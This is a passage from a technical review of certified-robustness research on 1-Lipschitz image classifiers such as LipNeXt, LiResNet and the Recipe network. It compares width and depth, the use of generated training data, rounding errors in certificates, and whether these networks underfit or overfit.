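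Their plain LipConvnets allow a closer comparison, in which width helped slightly more than depth on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, doubling the initial width of a 10-layer network from 32 to 64 channels raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points with BRO, 0.8 with SOC and 0.6 with LOT. Going from 5 to 20 layers added 0.3 to 0.6 points. Each change roughly quadruples the parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, the extra width added 0.3 points with BRO and 0.8 with SOC, while the extra depth added almost nothing.

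### How LipNeXt works

The networks in these comparisons have at most about 100 million parameters, partly because orthogonal convolutions are expensive to train. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids most of that cost. Each block computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b)

Here X holds W channels at each position of a grid, and R and M are learned orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. S moves some channels to neighbouring positions, σ is the activation, and p and b are learned constants that do not affect distances. R and M have W² entries each in every block and account for nearly all the parameters.

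LipNeXt stores its orthogonal matrices directly instead of converting unconstrained weights into them. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, called a manifold, and adding the gradient to a matrix Q would move it off this surface. The optimizer therefore removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, which leaves a step described by a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. It then replaces Q with Q·exp(A), which is also orthogonal.

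SOC defines its layers with the same exponential, and there A can be large. In LipNeXt, A is one small training step, so a few terms of the series are enough. If the norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so one step stretches a vector by at most about 0.8 parts per million. These errors can build up because they never shrink a vector, and a thousand steps at that limit could stretch some vectors by 0.08%.

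Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. To steady training, they also regularly return to an earlier version of the weights and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then. On CIFAR-10, omitting either step lowered certified accuracy by less than one point.

This design also avoids a problem that Li and colleagues found in orthogonal convolutions, which form thousands of separate regions that small training steps cannot move between. Square orthogonal matrices form only two such regions, with determinants 1 and −1.

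The blocks use a shift S instead of convolutions. S moves one sixteenth of the channels up one position, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, and leaves the other three quarters in place. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. R mixes the channels before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of channels.

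Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that process each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves length only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The theorem holds when the filter is small relative to the grid, as it usually is, but not in general. For example, on a 3×3 grid, a filter with 7/9 in the centre and −2/9 everywhere else also preserves length.

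Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the share of channels shifted. It was 53.6% with none shifted, 73.2% with a quarter and 67.4% with all. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about where things are in the image. The constants p, which differ from position to position, help supply that information.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to fixed rotations. Hu and colleagues use β = 0.75, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.7 points across the activations they tested. After the last block, the network treats each channel's values over the whole grid as a vector and passes the lengths of these vectors to the classification layer.

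### Depth and width at equal size

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt at different depths and widths, using 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes to save computation. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at a radius of 1, with depth in the rows and width in the columns.

| Blocks | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 | 5,792 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | 22.4 | | | | 28.6 |
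| 16 | | | 24.7 | | | 29.2 | |
| 32 | 22.9 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | | |
| 64 | | | 26.9 | 29.6 | | | |
| 128 | | | 26.8 or 28.9 | | | | |

A network with 32 blocks of 2,048 channels has 256 million parameters and reached 26.2%. Doubling its width to 4,096 channels or extending it to 128 blocks raises the count to a billion parameters. The extra width adds 3.8 points, while the extra depth adds only 0.6, using the lower of the two figures for the 128-block network.

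The advantage of width depends on the starting depth. For each of the four networks with 2,048 channels and fewer than 128 blocks, the next table compares the gain from doubling the depth with the average gain per doubling of parameters from widening the network to a billion parameters.

| Starting depth | Gain from doubling depth | Gain per doubling of parameters through width |
|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks | 2.3 | 1.6 |
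| 16 blocks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 32 blocks | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 64 blocks | −0.1 or 2.0 | 2.7 |

Depth helps more at 8 blocks, the two are equal at 16, and width helps more at 32. This fits the results at a billion parameters, where 32 blocks did best, but certified accuracy there ranged only from 28.6% to 30.0% across depths of 8 to 128 blocks. By comparison, increasing the size from 64 million to a billion parameters at 32 blocks added 7.1 points.

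LipNeXt's design may explain part of the early benefit of depth. Each block moves information by at most one position, so after 8 blocks a position can receive information only from within 8 steps. On a 16×16 grid like LiResNet's, that covers just over half of the positions, even with wrap-around. Designs that spread information faster might need fewer blocks.

### Two results for one network

The network with 128 blocks of 2,048 channels appears twice in the paper, in the series with fixed width and in the series with a billion parameters. Its certified accuracy is 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other, and its clean accuracy is 47.5% and 50.1%, respectively. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The other networks that appear in two series have identical results in both, presumably because each was trained only once.

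With the higher figure, quadrupling the depth adds 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the same growth through width, so width still helps more, but by a much smaller margin. The higher figure would also mean a gain of 2 points between 64 and 128 blocks, so it is unclear whether accuracy stops improving at 64.

One possible cause is that the billion-parameter runs used better training settings. That would inflate all the width gains in the table above, since each was calculated from a billion-parameter network. A comparison at half that size avoids the problem. Starting again from 32 blocks of 2,048 channels, doubling the parameters adds 2.0 points if done through width and 0.7 points if done through depth.

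Random variation between training runs is another possibility. Hu and colleagues report neither repeat runs nor error bars. Altstidl and colleagues report shifts of 0.5 to 1 point from a new random seed or a small change in settings. A shift of that size could reverse the order of the best billion-parameter networks, since 32 blocks led 64 by only 0.4 points. Variation of 2 points seems less likely, because the results for 32 blocks rise smoothly with width, by 1.6 to 2.0 points per step.

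A misprint could also explain the discrepancy, and the grid seems to contain another misprint. The network with 8 blocks of 2,048 channels has a listed clean accuracy of 30.7%, almost 13 points below the 16-block network, but its certified accuracy is only 2.3 points lower. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the grid.

### One and two billion parameters on ImageNet

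Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 32 blocks at two widths on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained separate networks for the two radii. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 35.0 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 37.6 | |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 40.7 | |
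| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels | 1 billion | No | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels | 2 billion | No | 41.2 | 22.4 |

Widening LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1, so accuracy was still rising with width. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated images, but it has 23 times as many parameters. Adding generated images alone raised BRONet's accuracy by 3.1 points. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet or test a deeper network on the full dataset.

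Clean accuracy is much lower when a network is trained for certification at the larger radius. The billion-parameter network trained for radius 1 classified 40.2% of the images correctly, compared with 55.9% for the one trained for radius 36/255.

Training was fast for networks of this size. On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. BRONet needs higher precision because its Fourier transforms use complex numbers, which current software can't handle in bfloat16. Hu and colleagues could not train LiResNet reliably in bfloat16 because its values occasionally overflowed.

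### Whether skip connections are needed

Prach and colleagues found that layers with a built-in skip connection (convex potential, SLL and SOC) generally did best. Layers that start training as the identity (AOL and LOT) came next, and layers with neither property (BCOP and Cayley) came last. The ranking had exceptions, such as LOT beating SLL on CIFAR-10. Their networks had no skip connections outside the layers.

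They suggest that what matters is how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. When MaxMin follows layers that are far from the identity, the hidden values of different images become more alike, so the logits differ less and the margins are small. Prach and colleagues saw no sign that shrinking gradients held back AOL, SLL or the convex potential layer, but they found that with the sandwich layer, the gradient at the first layer was about 500,000 times smaller than at the last dense layer.

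A very deep 1-Lipschitz network can be trained without an additive skip connection. LipNeXt trained with 128 blocks, although neither the formula for its block nor its published code adds the block's input to its output. The plain ConvNet that Hu and colleagues tested alongside LiResNet, however, failed to converge at 18.

A LipNeXt block can still pass on much of its input unchanged. Three quarters of the channels stay in place during the shift, a quarter bypass the absolute value, and the absolute value leaves positive numbers as they are. Hu and colleagues offer a similar reason for the slightly lower accuracy at β = 1, where no channel bypasses the activation. This agrees with Prach and colleagues' explanation, but neither group compared otherwise identical networks with and without a skip connection. Such a connection might still make blocks beyond the 32nd more useful.

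The published code is only a sketch of the block. It uses the height of the grid, instead of the number of channels, to calculate how many channels the absolute value applies to. On a 16×16 grid, the activation would then affect only 12 channels out of thousands. The training code presumably does not contain this error.

### Rounding errors in wide networks

Low-precision arithmetic makes large networks practical, but the proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified program. For normally trained networks in float32, the usual 32-bit format, Murray found them only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. In float16, another 16-bit format, they occurred at radii of up to 0.009. No attack in float32 refuted the certificate of an ordinary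 test image at the usual radii.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray added a huge constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network's output, but in float32 the cancellation leaves large rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, attacks then refuted 370 certificates at a radius of 0.141, or 7.9% of those issued.

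Murray's own certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin, and this correction leaves fewer predictions certified as width grows. For dense networks with five hidden layers on a particle physics dataset, it lowered the share of certified predictions by 0.42 percentage points at a width of 128 units and by 5.93 points at 1,024. Measuring part of the rounding error in advance, by running the network at higher precision, kept the drop to at most 1.4 points. Murray did not run a similar series for depth.

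The method certified nothing in float16. It rejects any layer where the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. bfloat16 is coarser, with a relative error of up to 1/256, so the product for LipNeXt's 4,096 channels is 16. In float32, the product is about 0.0002.

LipNeXt's certificates may still be correct. The 16-bit limit describes a worst case, and graphics cards usually add up bfloat16 products in float32, which makes the real errors much smaller. Hu and colleagues do not say which format they used to compute the certificates. Running the trained networks in float32 would remove most of the concern, and comparing the results with those in bfloat16 would show how many certificates depend on rounding.

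## Whether the networks underfit or overfit

A network underfits if its certified accuracy is low even on its training images, in which case it needs more capacity. It overfits robustly if its certified accuracy is high on training images but stalls or falls on test images, in which case it needs more data. Researchers have reported both problems on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues write in the *Recipe* paper that a LiResNet with a dozen blocks of about 512 channels lacks the capacity even to overfit the dataset. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fit practically all of its training images, with certificates.

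Underfitting and overfitting are also both reported within single lines of work. In the introduction to *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues say that Lipschitz-based models often underfit datasets as small as CIFAR-100, but later in the paper they attribute a drop in certified accuracy to robust overfitting. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues found Tiny-ImageNet so easy to overfit that they also blanked out random patches of its training images. None of these three papers lists certified accuracy on the training images, which would show whether the networks underfit or overfit.

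### Fitting CIFAR-10 with certificates

Prach and Lampert used two networks for their fitting experiments, one with 15 convolutional layers of the convex potential type and the other a purely dense network of eight AOL layers, 3,072 units wide, with about 66 million weights. They trained both for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or distorting the images), so the networks saw the same 50,000 images in every epoch. The loss had an offset of √2, the margin for a certified radius of 1. That radius is seven times the usual 36/255.

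Both networks fit the training images robustly, and the dense one certified almost all of them even at a radius of 1. Certified accuracy was far lower on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert show these results only as curves. The convolutional network from their principal-component experiments also overfit, despite ordinary augmentation. Trained on the full images with a milder loss, it scored 93% on training images and 62% on test images.

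The result at radius 1 also shows that the cap on margins is not what limits these networks. Two images of different classes can both have certificates at radius 1 only if they are at least 2 apart, so nearly all the training images must be that far from images of other classes. Certificates at 36/255 need a distance of only 0.28.

A certificate at the usual radius of 36/255 requires a margin of only about 0.2, so the ceiling of 2.0 that Lai and colleagues saw in their training margins doesn't indicate underfitting at that radius either.

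Prach and Lampert caution that although their networks had enough capacity for 50,000 images, the networks might not be able to robustly fit the whole distribution that CIFAR-10 is sampled from. They expect larger networks to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude, but they conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck.

### The *Recipe* network

Hu and colleagues instead thought the networks underfit, so they looked for ways to add capacity. Their baseline was the LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels, already trained on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table shows certified accuracy in percent as they added changes one at a time.

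| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet baseline | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Plus 8 dense layers before the classification layer | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Plus orthogonal weights in the layers that turn the grid into a vector | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Plus orthogonalized residual form for the 8 dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Plus better generated images, and more of them per real image | 78.1 | 50.1 |

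The eight dense layers have 2,048 units each, so they add about 34 million weights to the baseline's 49 million. They raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, the largest gain from any architectural change. Using 16 layers instead of eight added only another 0.3 points. Hu and colleagues also tried layers that mix information between distant parts of the image, but these changed certified accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

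The next two changes together added 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 without adding weights, so only about three fifths of the architectural gain came from a larger network. The rest came from weights that were easier to train or gave tighter bounds.

With the final training setup, Hu and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the dense layers on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy ranged from 75.4% with AOL to 78.1% with their own layers. A matrix exponential matched the 78.1% but took 58% longer per epoch. Ordinary dense layers under GloRo reached 77.0%. The ordinary layers did poorly early in training and overtook the SLL and sandwich layers only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs, so the ranking would have been different after a shorter run.

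The same recipe raised certified accuracy from 33.6% to 37.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 35.0% to 38.3% on ImageNet, where the earlier network had used no generated images. At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the *Recipe* network still trailed randomized smoothing, reaching 69.5% compared with 79.3% for the best smoothing method that Hu and colleagues list.

### Mixing real and generated images

The final step in the table combines a better diffusion model, a filter and a higher share of generated images. Hu and colleagues tested the share separately, using the better model's filtered images throughout:

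| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained only on generated images scored 6.2 points higher than networks trained only on real images, although the diffusion model had learned from the real ones.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that generated images are easier and so take up less of the network's limited capacity. They base this on training accuracy, which rises faster on generated images. Ordinary networks have the capacity to fit hard images too and learn from them, which would explain why too many generated images can lower ordinary accuracy.

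The results for generated images alone fit this account poorly. These images are the easiest training set, yet training on them alone gave lower certified accuracy than training on any mixture of real and generated images. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with the network's inability to overfit 50,000 real images. A simpler explanation is that generated images differ somewhat from real ones, so training still requires some real images to correct for the difference.

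Training may also have been faster partly because the generated images were less distorted than the real ones, and therefore easier to fit. In the LiResNet experiments, RandAugment applied random distortions such as rotations and colour changes to the real images but not to the generated ones. The *Recipe* experiments kept most of those settings.

The amount of computation may also have differed. At 1:3, each training step used 256 real and 768 generated images, while the earlier LiResNet runs at 1:1 used 256 of each. If the *Recipe* comparison also kept 256 real images per step, raising the share of generated images increased the total number of images per step.

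The filter relied on a classifier trained on 940 million outside photographs, so the 78.1% does not come from CIFAR-10 data alone. The filter's small gains at 1:1 suggest that most of the improvement would remain without it, but Hu and colleagues did not test the 1:3 mixture unfiltered.

### Larger networks gain more from generated images

Together, the LiResNet and *Recipe* results show how network size and data interact. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The right-hand column is for results with the older diffusion model's unfiltered images at a 1:1 ratio.

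| Dataset | Network | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With the added and orthogonalized layers | 69.2 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | With the added and orthogonalized layers | 39.0 | 46.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the architectural changes add 2.3 points without generated images and 5.6 with them. On CIFAR-100, they add 0.7 and 5.0. Most of the larger network's gain depends on having more images to train on.

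On CIFAR-10, the larger network gained 6.4 points from the easy images and the smaller one only 3.1. This counts against the view that easy images help by relieving a shortage of capacity, because the larger network should then have needed them less. One would expect this pattern if 50,000 images are too few for the larger network and capacity becomes the limit once there are more. Prach and Lampert read the evidence similarly, and they cite the *Recipe* network as a sign that a better design can extend the gains from generated images.

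The comparison comes from two papers with different settings. The LiResNet runs trained for radii of up to 72/255 and the *Recipe* runs for up to 108/255, which probably lowered the larger network's accuracy at 36/255. If the drop was similar with and without generated images, it does not affect the interaction.

Lai and colleagues retrained the *Recipe* network on real images only and reached 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on CIFAR-100, somewhat more than Hu and colleagues had. By these figures, the architectural changes add 2.9 and 1.9 points without generated images, so the interaction is smaller but still present.

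Lai and colleagues also report results for the *Recipe* network at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised certified accuracy by 8.3 points at 36/255, 9.8 at 72/255 and 10.2 at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, the gains at the same radii were 8.2, 8.6 and 7.3 points, but the last is proportionally the largest because certified accuracy at 108/255 started at only 19.2%. Certificates at larger radii seem to depend more on data. However, the runs with generated images also used larger batches and no weight decay, so the data may not account for all of the gains.

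### LipNeXt on the small datasets

LipNeXt, the convolution-free design, extends the comparison to larger networks. All the networks in the table have 32 blocks and differ only in width. The figures are in percent.

| Dataset | Generated images | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
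| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 256 million | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
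| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network's size on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. With generated images, doubling the size again raised it at every radius, but the gains at 72/255 and 108/255 were only 0.6 to 0.9 points on both CIFAR datasets, no more than changing the random seed can produce.

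Hu and colleagues attribute the falling certified accuracy of their larger networks to robust overfitting on a small dataset, which Leslie Rice and colleagues described for adversarial training in 2020. The improvement with generated images supports this explanation. But in Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images while it fell on the test images, and Hu and colleagues do not report such a rise on the training images for LipNeXt.

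A shift in the balance between clean and certified accuracy could produce similar numbers. Clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the same comparison, and earlier experiments with AOL networks showed that a loss with a smaller offset also raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at 108/255, with little change at 36/255. A larger network trained with the same loss settings may settle at a different point in this trade-off. In that case, it would need new loss settings but not necessarily more data.

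CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet do not show the drop. The larger network did better on both at every radius, even though they have far fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, possibly because they are harder and a network of this size still underfits them. Whether a network underfits or overfits would then depend on its size relative to the task, and 256 million parameters could be too many for CIFAR-10 at 108/255 and too few for CIFAR-100.

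### How both claims can hold

Different training conditions explain much of the contradiction. Prach and Lampert were trying to make their networks overfit, while Hu and colleagues were trying to prevent overfitting.

| | Prach and Lampert's fitting runs | *Recipe* runs |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | None | Crops, flips and RandAugment |
| Epochs | 3,000 | 800 |
| Loss | Fixed offset, for a radius of 1 | EMMA, for radii of up to 108/255 |

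Augmentation probably matters most. It replaces 50,000 fixed images with an almost unlimited supply of variants, and a network can fail to fit all the variants while having ample capacity for the originals. Prach and Lampert measured the effect on images reduced to their first 16 principal components. Their network's certified accuracy on these training images at 36/255 was 64% with augmentation and 97% without. The difference must be smaller on full images, since certified accuracy was already 93% with augmentation, but RandAugment distorts images more than the crops, flips and blank patches used in that experiment.

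The loss can make the same network underfit or overfit. With the version of EMMA that demands the full margin from the start, networks underfitted unless Hu and colleagues weakened the augmentation or reduced the training radius, and then the networks could show robust overfitting instead. This is the most direct evidence that underfitting is not a fixed property of the architecture, although the LiResNet paper gives no figures for it.

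Whether a network overfits also depends on training time. Prach and Lampert found that robust overfitting takes many epochs, so a network that has not fit its training set after 800 epochs may still do so after 3,000. More training would not necessarily improve results on test images. The LiResNet that supposedly could not overfit reached 66.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images, while the network that had certified 93% of its training images reached 62%.

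A larger radius is harder to fit, but the dense AOL network fit the training images even at a radius of 1. The radius also affects how well the fit carries over to new images and how much of the remaining robustness can be certified. The *Recipe* network withstood AutoAttack on 82.3% of test images at 36/255 and 69.6% at 108/255, which is 4 and 16 points more than it could certify. Low certified accuracy at 108/255 can therefore reflect a loose certificate as well as a poor fit.

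1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10, so the strong form of the underfitting claim is wrong. A weaker form may still be right, that a LiResNet of about 50 million parameters cannot robustly fit heavily augmented images in 800 epochs. If so, more capacity could help alongside more data, as the interaction in the *Recipe* results suggests.

### An experiment that would decide

Nobody appears to have varied network size, data and radius together. LipNeXt comes closest, but it doesn't include the 512-million-parameter network without generated images or the 64-million-parameter one with them. A full test on CIFAR-10 would train all three sizes for each of the three usual radii, with and without generated images. That makes 18 combinations, or 54 runs with three random seeds each. Augmentation, batch size and the number of training steps should stay the same, and a few extra runs without RandAugment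 would show how much of any underfitting it causes.

Each network needs four certified accuracies: on the original training images without augmentation, on the generated images it trained on, on new images from the same diffusion model, and on the test images. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

- If certified accuracy is low on the training images and rises with size there and on the test images, the networks underfit.
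- If it is high on the training images and adding size improves only that figure, they overfit.
- If it is high on new generated images but low on test images, the diffusion model's errors are the limit.

The drop at 108/255 needs one more check, which is to retune the loss for the 256-million-parameter network. If the retuned network can match the smaller one at that radius and keep its lead at 36/255, the drop came from the balance between accuracy and margins. If it cannot, and certified accuracy on the training images is high, robust overfitting is the better explanation.

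Anyone with the trained networks could partly answer this question without new training by measuring how many training images the networks certify, since certification takes so little time.
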